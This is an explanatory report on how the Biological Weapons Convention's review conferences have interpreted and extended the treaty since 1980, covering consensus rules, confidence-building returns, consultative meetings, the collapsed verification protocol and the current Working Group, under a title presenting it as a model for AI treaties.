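# The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences as a model for AI treaties

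## What is a BWC review conference, and how can it change the treaty without amending it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, entered into force on 26 March 1975, and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. By April 2026 it had 189 states parties, the countries legally bound by it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

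The Biological Weapons Convention relies on review conferences, held about every five years, where states parties examine how the treaty is working and decide on additions. It has no inspectors and no permanent organisation like the one that oversees the chemical weapons ban. The treaty's text has not changed since 1972, and most of what governments have added alongside it came out of these conferences.

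### The text of 1972

Article I forbids states parties from ever developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs, toxins or other biological agents when the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters tied the ban to purpose rather than to a list of forbidden organisms, an approach that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A list would have outlawed medical research, because the same bacterium can go into a vaccine trial or a bomb, and it would have missed whatever biologists learned to make after 1972. Under Article I, a laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state that holds tonnes of the same strain with no medical use for it is in breach. In the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026), the legal scholar Barry de Vries explains that this technologically neutral wording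 covers every agent, including any that science later produces. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

The list of banned acts does not include use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and de Vries writes that the negotiators did not want a parallel prohibition. A review conference later dealt with the gap.

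Two articles cover suspected violations. Article V commits states parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems in applying the convention. Under Article VI, a state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and the other states parties must cooperate with any investigation it opens (United Nations, 2025). Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Three of the five (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are also the BWC's depositaries, the governments that receive each country's instrument of ratification.

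Under Article XI, any state party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority, currently 95 states, has accepted it. But it binds only the states that accept it, each from the date of its own acceptance, according to a summary by NTI, a US non-profit that tracks weapons treaties. An amended BWC would therefore exist in two versions until every state party had accepted the change.

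The review conferences are based on Article XII of the convention. It called for a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty entered into force, or earlier if a majority of parties asked, to check that the convention's purposes and provisions "are being realised". The review had to take account of new scientific and technological developments.

### Why each conference depends on the one before

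Article XII refers to "a conference", in the singular, so the treaty required nothing further once states parties had met in 1980. *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018), a history by the convention's small UN-hosted staff, describes how the series continued. The first conference decided that a second should take place between 1985 and 1990, and the second decided on a third by 1991. From 1991 the conferences also recommended a meeting at least every five years, and in 2011 states parties changed "recommended" to "decided".

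States parties made that decision and could still revisit it. In 2016 they agreed to hold the ninth conference no later than 2021. The pandemic delayed the preparatory meetings, so they moved the conference to August 2022, "exceptionally and without setting a precedent", and later to November. The tenth is due in 2027, but CBW Events (2026) reported that states parties had not yet set the dates as of August 2026.

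The same dependence applies to the treaty's arrangements between conferences. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that states parties have to take certain decisions just to keep existing arrangements in place. For example, the Implementation Support Unit will close if they fail to renew its mandate, which now runs to 2027.

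### Inside one conference

The ninth conference, in 2022, is a useful example because one of its main stages failed. Its *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records the sequence of stages.

A preparatory committee, open to all states parties, met first for one day in December 2021 and then from 4 to 11 April 2022, with 115 delegations. It recommended an agenda and rules of procedure, settled the dates and chose a candidate for president. The presidency rotates among regional groups, and it was the turn of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of mostly developing countries. That group gave up its turn but kept its right to preside over the tenth conference, so the Western Group nominated an Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini. For most of the BWC's history, these committees spent a few days on procedure alone. In 2016 states parties added a five-day session on substance,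 which Revill and colleagues consider a useful innovation, partly because delegates had no text to argue over yet and could just raise their concerns.

The committee also ordered nine background papers from the Implementation Support Unit, on subjects including the convention's finances, its membership, and the agreements that earlier conferences had reached on each article. For four of the papers, including those on compliance and on new science, the unit compiled whatever states parties sent in, which can be rather little. Revill and colleagues count 29 contributors to the 2016 compliance paper, out of 177 states parties. Governments made their own proposals in separate working papers.

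The conference proper ran from 28 November to 16 December 2022 in Geneva, with 137 states parties present. Delegates elected the president, adopted the agenda and rules, and then made national statements in a general debate. The Committee of the Whole, which is open to every delegation, then reviewed the convention article by article over 11 meetings, collecting proposals for what the conference should declare about each article. On 12 December it had a compilation of all the proposals but no consensus on it.

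Meanwhile the president held informal consultations with the help of six facilitators, diplomats who each looked for common ground on one subject, such as scientific review or finances. The rules also provide for a Drafting Committee to edit texts that the conference refers to it, but the committee never formally met in 2022.

On the last day, a final plenary adopts a final document, which normally has three parts: a procedural report, a final declaration, and a section of decisions and recommendations for the coming years. The final declaration contains a solemn declaration on the treaty's overall aims and an article-by-article review. States parties first wrote a section of decisions and recommendations in 2002, because they could not agree on an article-by-article review, and then kept the practice.

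The 2022 conference adopted only the first and third parts of its final document, so it produced no final declaration. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings, writes in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that Bencini announced on the final day that consensus on the second part's contents had been impossible. Accounts of the BWC often don't distinguish the final document from the final declaration.

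### When one state objects

Consensus here means that a decision passes only if no state objects. The treaty does not require consensus. Under rule 28 of the BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, a simple majority decides procedural questions. On matters of substance, delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and keeps trying to bring them to agreement. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision if they are also a majority of the states taking part. In 2022, that would have required at least 69 votes.

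Revill and colleagues found that nobody has ever used this power. Most of the people they interviewed thought a vote could backfire and split the membership, though some experts would accept one if nothing else allowed progress. Timing is also a practical obstacle, because a president can hardly claim to have exhausted all efforts at consensus before the last day, when fewer than 48 hours remain.

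So an objection usually works as a veto, and the president has to find a way around it. The simplest way is to delete the disputed words. Another is to leave the question to a later meeting. Guthrie saw both happen in 2022 and called them "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Delegates can also keep a dispute out of the text by postponing it. In 1980 they set aside a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk until they had agreed the final declaration. A conference about to collapse can suspend itself, as one did in December 2001 for almost a year, though even that decision required consensus (Pearson and Sims, 2002).

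A state that blocks a new final declaration prevents additions to the earlier ones, which remain on record. It can do more damage when an arrangement has an expiry date, because its objection to renewal is enough to end the arrangement.

The results so far, drawn mainly from the Implementation Support Unit's history and from Revill and colleagues, are these:

| Conference | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
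| First | 3–21 March 1980 | Final declaration; any state party may request a consultative meeting |
| Second | 8–26 September 1986 | Final declaration; annual information returns, the confidence-building measures (CBMs) |
| Third | 9–27 September 1991 | Final declaration; more CBMs and an expert group on verification |
| Fourth | 25 November–6 December 1996 | Final declaration; reaffirmed that the convention prohibits use |
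| Fifth | 19 November–7 December 2001; 11–22 November 2002 | No final declaration; a programme of annual meetings |
| Sixth | 20 November–8 December 2006 | Final declaration; Implementation Support Unit created |
| Seventh | 5–22 December 2011 | Final declaration; assistance database and sponsorship programme |
| Eighth | 7–25 November 2016 | Final declaration; no detailed work programme |
| Ninth | 28 November–16 December 2022 | No final declaration; Working Group on strengthening the convention |
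| Tenth | Due in 2027 | Dates not set as of August 2026 |

### Amendment, protocol or understanding

States parties that want to add something to the BWC can amend it under Article XI, which splits the membership as described above. They can instead negotiate a protocol, a separate treaty attached to the BWC, which leaves the original text unchanged and binds only the states that join it. A group of states parties worked on one from 1995 to 2001, under a mandate to draft proposals for "a legally binding instrument", but did not finish.

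The remaining route is the additional understanding, an agreed reading of a treaty article recorded in a final declaration. The official definition, which Revill and colleagues quote, covers text that "interprets, defines or elaborates the meaning or scope" of a provision, and also instructions, guidelines or recommendations on how to carry it out. The 1996 statement that the convention prohibits the use of biological weapons is interpretive. It left the text of Article I unchanged and recorded how states parties read it. Article I bars states from developing, acquiring or keeping these weapons, and a state can hardly use a weapon without doing one of those things.

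Understandings are politically binding, which means that governments have made a commitment to one another that nobody can enforce as treaty law. They can still have legal consequences, because Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires an interpreter to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on what a treaty means or how to apply it. A judge or foreign ministry lawyer interpreting Article I of the BWC must therefore consider any reading the parties have agreed on since 1972, along with the text itself.

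In the 2010s the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, considered whether a conference decision counts as such an agreement. In its *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-sixth session*, the Commission accepted that decisions of a conference of states parties could result in a subsequent agreement, though not automatically. In its commentary, it explained that the parties must be aware of the interpretation and accept it. The 1996 sentence on use looks like a strong candidate, because it states a reading of the treaty and no delegation blocked it. A paragraph that only urges states to cooperate more does not interpret the treaty. Attendance complicates this a little, since some states parties miss every conference, and a lawyer would have to argue that their silence amounted to acceptance.

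Even a clear subsequent agreement does not settle a dispute by itself. The International Law Commission calls interpretation "a single combined operation", and the interpreter weighs the agreement together with the treaty's wording, context and purpose. An interpretation also needs some basis in that wording. It would be very hard to read Article V's promise to consult as a duty to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory, so an obligation of that sort needs an amendment or a protocol.

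Governments nonetheless have good reason to prefer understandings, largely because ratification is slow and difficult. To join the BWC, a state follows its own constitutional process. UNODA notes that this often includes a vote in parliament, after which the head of state or government or the foreign minister signs an instrument and the state deposits it with at least one depositary. Nearly 190 governments would have to go through something similar for an amendment or a protocol, each on its own timetable and with its own domestic opponents. Four countries that signed the BWC before 1975 have still not ratified it. For an additional understanding, a delegation needs only instructions from its capital not to object. The text is then final for all members at once on the last afternoon of the conference, with no parliament involved.

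The drawback of this method is that a single delegation can veto an understanding and keep it out of the final declaration, whereas an amendment could enter into force among 95 willing states even if all the others objected.

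## What have the conferences added since 1980, and how well has it worked?

Despite the veto, states parties have agreed since 1980 on interpretations of the treaty's text, a procedure for raising suspicions, an annual exchange of information, and a small permanent staff. The interpretations have probably worked best, because governments have little more to do once a conference has adopted them. The other measures depend on what governments do afterwards, and their results have been mixed.

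### Readings that kept the ban current

Biologists made the first recombinant DNA in the year the treaty opened for signature. Article I's test of purpose is meant to cover whatever they have made since, but a government could still try to argue that a toxin assembled by chemists, or an organism built in a laboratory, is not what the negotiators had in mind. The conferences have worked hard to rule out that argument.

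*The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, Graham Pearson's briefing paper for delegates to the 2001 conference, compares what successive conferences said about Article I. In 1980 states parties recorded only that Article I had been broad enough to cover "recent" developments. In 1986 they named microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology as fields that worried them, declared that Article I "applies to all such developments", and added that the ban extends to synthetic copies of natural toxins. The BWC Implementation Support Unit interprets the 1986 text as covering all relevant science, current and future. In 1996 states parties added molecular biology and genome studies to the list.

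Nicholas Sims (2007), in *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that delegates in 1991 accidentally moved the words "naturally or artificially created or altered" to after "toxins", and that the 1996 conference kept the new order. The words could then be read as applying only to toxins and not to man-made microbes. The 2006 conference moved them back. It also considered adding fields such as synthetic biology, proteomics and nanotechnology to the list of sciences. A longer list might have looked complete, so delegates replaced the list with one sentence declaring that Article I applies to every relevant development, in the life sciences or outside them.

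None of this required new law, because Article I already covered these things. But every government had now agreed on the record that it did, so a state that builds a synthetic pathogen for a weapon can't easily claim that the treaty is ambiguous about them.

The 1996 conference similarly agreed that the convention prohibits use "under all circumstances". This is broader than the Geneva Protocol, since many countries joined the protocol while keeping a right to retaliate in kind. Pearson thought the 1996 wording strong and hoped the next conference would also affirm that Article I covers crop pests and disease-carrying insects released as weapons, and that a government attacking part of its own population with biological agents would be acting for "hostile purposes". The conference of 2001–2002 adopted no final declaration, so it settled neither question.

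Conferences have extended other articles too. The 1986 conference accepted Finland's proposal that the ban on transfers in Article III covers any recipient, including subnational groups. The 2006 conference added a call for national export controls and two paragraphs on scientists' responsibilities that grew out of the 2005 annual meeting. Sims notes that this call would not have been acceptable earlier, when many developing countries suspected that export controls were protectionist.

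The interpretations agreed at past conferences are a little fragile. In 2006 the United States would not accept a general sentence recognising the "enduring value" of past final declarations, because the 1996 declaration had endorsed verification. Delegates instead reaffirmed the important understandings article by article. These understandings are also harder to track than they should be. In *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, Pearson and Sims complain that the official compilation prepared for the 2011 conference gave the agreed language without showing how it had changed. They do not think every change was an improvement.

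Nobody can show that any of these sentences stopped a weapons programme. But they make it very hard for a government to argue that new science or an omission in the original treaty frees it from its obligations, and adopting them takes almost no resources.

### Consultative meetings

Article V provides no procedure for the consultations it requires. At the 1980 conference, states parties agreed that any of them could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all. The 1986 conference set out what such a meeting could do, and the 1991 conference added deadlines. After a request, the depositaries must hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal meeting must open within 60 days.

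Cuba made the first request, in 1997. It alleged that a US aircraft crossing the island the previous October had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. The United States replied that the pilot had only made smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner. States parties met in Geneva in August 1997, and several governments then sent written assessments. In December the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, given the subject's technical complexity and the time that had passed.

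Russia made the second request in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of carrying out military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it and said the laboratories were public health facilities that had received US help with safety and disease surveillance. The September meeting ended without consensus on the allegations. Russia then lodged the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

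The procedure brings the accuser and the accused together within about two months and puts their claims on record, but it has never produced a finding. The meeting has no investigators of its own, and because it works by consensus, either side can block a conclusion against it. A government with a sincere complaint is therefore likely to get much the same inconclusive report as one running a propaganda campaign.

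### Confidence-building measures

The largest addition is the annual exchange of information that states parties began in 1987. The 1986 conference stated its purpose as "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". If a government learns that a neighbour has opened a high-containment laboratory, for example, it can check whether the neighbour has declared the building and what work goes on there.

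The 1986 conference agreed only an outline of the confidence-building measures. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), experts from 39 states parties met the following spring to design the forms and set an annual deadline of 15 April, which still applies. The 1991 conference made the main expansion, adding three forms, a section on biodefence, and a cover sheet where a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". In 2011 states parties made minor revisions and deleted one form, and they have not changed the forms since.

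| Form | What a state reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part 1: high-containment and other relevant laboratories. Part 2: national biodefence programmes | 1986; Part 2 added in 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | Policy on publishing relevant research | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986; deleted in 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
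| G | Vaccine production plants | 1991 |

Conferences have urged every state party to submit a return every year, even if only to tick the boxes on the cover sheet, but for most of the period fewer than half did. The unit's yearly figures run to 2021, and later figures come from announcements at meetings.

| Years | Number of returns, year by year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 |
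| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 |
| 2023 | 100 by 30 November |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025 | 102 by mid-August |

Participation in the exchange fell after 1996 and was lowest in 2003, soon after negotiations on a protocol collapsed. It first reached half the membership in 2021, 34 years after the exchange began. The number of returns reached 100 for the first time in 2023 (BioWeapons Prevention Project [BWPP], 2023), and in 2024 about 60% of states parties submitted returns, 113 in all. Daniel Feakes, the chief of the Implementation Support Unit, told delegates in August 2025 that he expected another record that year (United Nations, 2025).

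Feakes attributed the rise largely to outreach and greater interest from governments. Since 2022 his unit had run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 states parties. The number that had never sent in a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. This suggests that many of the governments that hadn't reported were short of staff or know-how rather than hiding something. National officials gave the unit similar reasons, saying they often have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries and too little time before the April deadline.

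### What a return cannot show

A high rate of return doesn't show that the returns are accurate or complete. The unit posts each one on a website as it arrives and has no mandate to analyse the contents, so it can't check whether an entry is accurate. A reader can't tell from the form alone whether it is complete, because a state would leave out a secret site. Russia, whose record includes the Soviet years, is one of nine countries credited with a return for every year from 1987 to 2021, yet the Soviet Union was running a large secret weapons programme in the first few of those years. Feakes reminded delegates that the CBMs are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance.

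A suspicious reader could still compare the returns with satellite images, scientific papers or intelligence, but few people seem to read them that closely. At a workshop in 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the national officials who deal with CBMs. It found that 29% never looked at other countries' returns, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did, and 7% did so regularly. The true share of regular readers is probably even lower, because these officials had come to Geneva for a workshop on the subject. Outsiders can do little of this checking, because about 65% of the 2025 returns were open only to other states parties. Language is also an obstacle because the UN has no budget for translating returns, although the unit's newer website offers machine translation.

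Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla of Hamburg University examine the exchange in *Toward a Stronger BTWC* (2006), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They start from the premise that transparency should deter violations, reassure others that nobody is misusing the technology, and reveal problems with the rules. They judge the CBMs on how regularly states report, whether the forms cover the right things, what happens to the data, and what a state gains by taking part.

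They found that nearly all Western states had reported at least occasionally in the decade before 2006, compared with about a third of the Non-Aligned Movement. Gaps and late returns also made the data hard to use. India had last reported in 1997, so a reader in 2005 couldn't know whether that return was still valid. Japan did not submit its 1994 and 1996 returns until 1998.

The contents were uneven as well. Some questions were unclear, and one did not specify whether a biodefence laboratory's staff total should include contractors. Spain left out the funding of its biodefence facilities, and Italy listed vaccine plants without naming the diseases. The forms asked about contacts between scientists, which reveal little about weapons, but did not cover aerosol studies or military vaccination programmes, which might be much more useful evidence.

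Even so, Hunger and Isla's study is the best evidence that the returns are worth reading. They added up the returns, which the UN office that received them was not allowed to do, and found that the number of declared biodefence programmes rose from 12 in 1992 to 21 in 2003. These programmes matter because defensive research can involve making or testing dangerous agents, and is closer to weapons work than most biology is. They also found that the number of laboratories at the highest level of containment fell from 43 in 1994 to 32 in 2003.

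Hunger and Isla concluded that the confidence-building measures had had limited effect, mainly for lack of participation and follow-up. They recommended electronic forms, help for states that struggled, a right for the UN to ask for missing returns, and some analysis of the contents. States parties have since accepted the electronic forms and the help, but not the UN right or the analysis. At the 2006 conference, Algeria objected even to reminders for overdue returns, arguing that reporting is not a legal obligation. As a result, the Implementation Support Unit may send a notice three months before the deadline, but Sims reports that it may not send reminders to a government that has missed the deadline.

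### The Implementation Support Unit

Until 2006 the convention had no permanent staff. Each conference and each annual meeting formally had its own secretariat, even when the same people did the work. The UN's disarmament department collected the CBM returns, copied them into a volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages, and posted it to diplomatic missions. For years it was unclear who should pay for this, because the UN had ruled out using its regular budget and states parties had not explicitly promised the money.

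A commission under Hans Blix, the former head of UN weapons inspections in Iraq, proposed a standing secretariat. Sims, in his contribution to the UNIDIR collection, also preferred a secretariat because it could change its work as needs changed. But he expected some governments to fear that it would keep expanding its role. He regarded a support unit with set tasks as second best, though much better than nothing. The 2006 conference chose the support unit, giving it three full-time staff in the UN's Geneva office and a five-year mandate. Its tasks were to service meetings, handle the CBMs and help persuade more countries to join. In 2011 states parties added a database for matching offers of assistance with requests, and in 2022 they agreed to one more post.

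According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), five officers and an intern from the unit staffed that December's meeting. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the equivalent treaty for chemical weapons, has around 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. The BWC's budget in the late 2010s was about $1.4 million a year, including both meetings and staff. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the chemical weapons organisation pays for inspectors and laboratories, which the BWC doesn't have. But it suggests how little the unit could take on if states parties asked it to do more than administration.

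States parties share the cost according to the UN's scale of contributions, and some pay late or not at all. This became a serious problem after the UN changed its financial rules. The money for a meeting must now be in hand before the meeting can take place, so a government that doesn't pay can put it at risk. By 2017 states parties were recording their concern about the convention's finances, and in 2018 they set up a reserve fund, which relies on voluntary donations.

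Much of the unit's most effective work also relies on donations. Voluntary contributions paid for the electronic reporting system and most of the outreach that led to the rise in CBM returns. Feakes warned in 2025 that the rise could reverse if the donations stopped, and suggested that states parties consider paying for the core work out of their regular contributions.

### What governments would accept

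All of these additions were undemanding and only politically binding, and each let governments decide how far to take part. A state can endorse every final declaration and skip its CBM return for 30 years without penalty. Sims wrote after the 2006 conference that states parties were strengthening the treaty in ways "that ask little of governments". He meant this partly as praise, because the low demands were the reason they could agree.

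More demanding proposals failed at the same conference. Britain and France wanted annual meetings to be able to make decisions without waiting five years for the next review conference, but the United States would not accept this. A plan to help states parties pass the national laws that the treaty requires looked likely to succeed until the final week. The United States wanted the plan to emphasize those laws, while Iran wanted it to emphasize peaceful cooperation in biology. Nobody could find wording that suited both, so the conference dropped the plan.

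## Why has the process not produced verification?

Verification, which usually means declarations backed by inspections, is the most demanding addition states parties have tried to make to the convention. They have worked on it since 1991, with long interruptions, and in 2026 were still negotiating what a future discussion of it should cover.

### The Soviet programme

The treaty grew out of a British draft that included verification provisions. The United States and the Soviet Union removed them when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM (2013), a presentation from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, stated that it had no biological weapons, and went on developing them until the early 1990s.

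The Soviet programme dated from 1928. Around 1972 Soviet leaders approved a more ambitious phase that used genetic engineering, for example to make anthrax and plague bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, some of them in a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat's institutes had one cover story for the public, that they did civilian research, and another for staff with some clearance, that the work was defensive. At Vector, the institute for viruses, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know about the offensive work.

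Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, and the BWC's procedures contributed nothing. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet returns for the BWC's confidence-building measures described a purely defensive programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected in October 1989. After debriefing him for months, Britain and the United States protested privately to Moscow in May 1990, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. When Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat deputy director, brought the draft denial to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister told him he knew "that none of what is written here is true". Alibekov defected in 1992.

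President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to calling the programme defensive. The official documents remain classified, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in the civilian branch.

Russia, Britain and the United States also agreed in 1992 to a series of site visits, which ran until 1994 and confirmed what the British and Americans already believed. Russian negotiators then insisted on settling rules and definitions before anyone could enter the military laboratories, and demanded access to US military medical laboratories overseas. The visits stopped, and the military sites stayed closed. So inspectors who had a defector's account could check it fairly well, but a host that had agreed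 to inspections in principle could still keep them out of the most important sites.

### The draft protocol

The 1991 review conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to identify possible verification measures. After it reported, a special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By 2001 the group had a 343-page draft full of bracketed alternatives, and its chairman, Tibor Tóth, reduced this to a 218-page compromise.

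Under Tóth's text, each state would have had to declare the facilities most relevant to the treaty. A new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and visited a few declared sites, chosen at random. Doubts about a declaration would have led first to written questions, then to a meeting, and if necessary to a clarification visit. States parties could also have sought an investigation of a suspected breach, inside a facility or in the area of a suspicious outbreak.

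More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had backed the draft protocol by 25 July 2001, when the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support it even with changes. His reasons (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*) rested largely on the difference between biology and chemistry. Chemical weapons inspectors can work from a list of plants, because it only makes economic sense to produce the key ingredients at a limited number of sites with recognisable equipment. A plant missing from the list is suspicious for that reason alone. In biology, almost any facility of some size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Governments would have declared an almost arbitrary selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that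 selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley added that his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give accurate or complete information.

He also thought the visits would do harm. An inspector could infer a company's expected market from the capacity of its plant, or learn its production methods from the layout. A company that used its right to shield this information might look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit that. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and so the most military secrets to lose. It saw no way to write declarations that would reveal a disguised weapons programme without also exposing its own defences.

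Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that Mahley was using the wrong standard. The group's mandate was to strengthen the convention, and it did not mention uncovering secret programmes. They thought the fair comparison was with what states parties already had:

| Stage | With the protocol | Under the BWC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Mandatory, with measures to ensure that states submit them | CBM returns, patchy and variable |
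| Follow-up | Analysis, and visits to randomly chosen sites | None |
| Doubts about a declaration | Questions, a meeting, then a clarification visit | None |
| Suspected breach | Consultation, then an investigation | Consultation under Article V, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Investigation in the field | Yes | Possibly by the UN Secretary-General, if the state concerned invites it |

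Supporters of the protocol expected a typical European country to declare only tens of facilities, and expected the declarations to contain no commercial secrets. They also noted that the United States had proposed much of this itself. In 1994 it asked for a mandatory regime with short-notice, on-site measures, covering commercial, academic and government facilities. In 1998 it joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Some Americans still supported the protocol in 2001. Two weeks before the rejection, at the congressional hearing where Mahley gave his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former ambassador Leonard called the protocol imperfect but argued that completing it would make the United States safer.

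The supporters were right that the US government had changed its position, but that doesn't show the new position was wrong. Mahley's point about numbers is strong. If a country has thousands of suitable laboratories and declares tens of them, anyone sensible who wants to cheat there will use an undeclared one.

Soviet documents offer some evidence about whether the risk of a visit would have deterred anyone. According to CISSM, by November 1986 the Politburo was setting a timetable for destroying its biological stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons, because it expected the future chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors onto Soviet territory. But advanced research continued, and the military won repeated extensions. This suggests that inspections can make stockpiles and factories risky to keep but do much less about research. That would have been a real improvement on the BWC alone,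 but it falls well short of proving that a country is complying.

### After the collapse

Mahley had warned Congress to expect a "very troublesome" review conference if no protocol was in sight. On the last day of the 2001 conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other delegations would not accept this, and the conference adjourned for almost a year. When it resumed, it agreed to hold annual meetings from 2003 to 2005 on subjects such as national laws, the security of dangerous pathogens and codes of conduct for scientists.

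The 2006 and 2011 conferences agreed similar programmes of meetings. The meetings helped a little by bringing scientists and officials together and producing ideas that later conferences adopted, but they had no mandate to negotiate verification. In 2016 states parties could not agree even on another detailed programme. Iran wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to resume and would not settle for more discussion meetings. The conference left the question to the annual meeting of December 2017, which approved a series of expert meetings for 2018 to 2020.

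### The Working Group

The ninth conference put verification back on the agenda in 2022 by creating the Working Group. Its mandate is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", on seven topics: peaceful cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for states attacked with biological weapons, and the convention's organisation and finances. It has 60 meeting days over four years. Littlewood and Lentzos report in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) that the group scheduled ten of those days for compliance and verification, more than for any other topic, but that by late 2024 delegates had spent more time on cooperation and science.

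The 2022 conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms. The first would advise states parties on new science. In the 2024 drafts, it had a body open to every state, a smaller committee of up to 30 members, and temporary groups for specialised questions. The second would match requests for help, such as equipment or training, with money from a voluntary fund, under a steering group of up to 21 states. Most countries receiving help would pay 15% of a project's cost. These proposals advanced faster than verification, probably because they would place much lighter demands on governments' laboratories.

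Littlewood and Lentzos describe three camps on verification. China, Iran and Russia want a single legally binding agreement. Many other states would like binding measures but would consider alternatives. The United States, Britain and the EU prefer to build up existing measures one at a time, and some of those could become binding. In November 2024, for instance, the United States and six other countries outlined an implementation organisation that could make familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories.

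Russia also wants agreed lists of pathogens and equipment, with quantities for judging compliance. This conflicts with Article I, under which compliance depends on what the agents are for. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and investigate any shortfall. Quantities of bacteria are less informative, because a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and a large stock may be for vaccines.

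The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but did not. Delegates had formally agreed around half of the draft by then, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). Including informally agreed passages, the share rose from about 60% at the start of the February 2026 session to 75% at its end, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). By the end of the August session it was 93.5%, a figure calculated by the Implementation Support Unit and reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

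These percentages may overstate how close the group is to success, because they measure only the amount of text agreed. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned in February that the remainder might be the hardest part. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional until delegates accept the whole report, and in August several of them refused to confirm passages they had already accepted in informal talks. The verification text only covers what a further working group should discuss, so even agreement on every paragraph would have left states parties with no inspectors and no duty to admit any.

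CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the disputes that remained in August:

- Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, and some of them want the text to condemn trade sanctions. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might help someone make a weapon. Delegates settled one paragraph on this by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but part of it stayed open.
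- Delegates disagreed on whether future verification measures must all be legally binding. The United States raised questions about that wording.
- Some states want the annual Meeting of States Parties to take decisions, so that the convention can adapt between review conferences. Others would leave that power with the review conference alone.

Meyer also postponed discussion of whether the new bodies should work by consensus. He wanted the tenth conference to be able to put the group's decisions into effect immediately, since the next opportunity would be in 2032.

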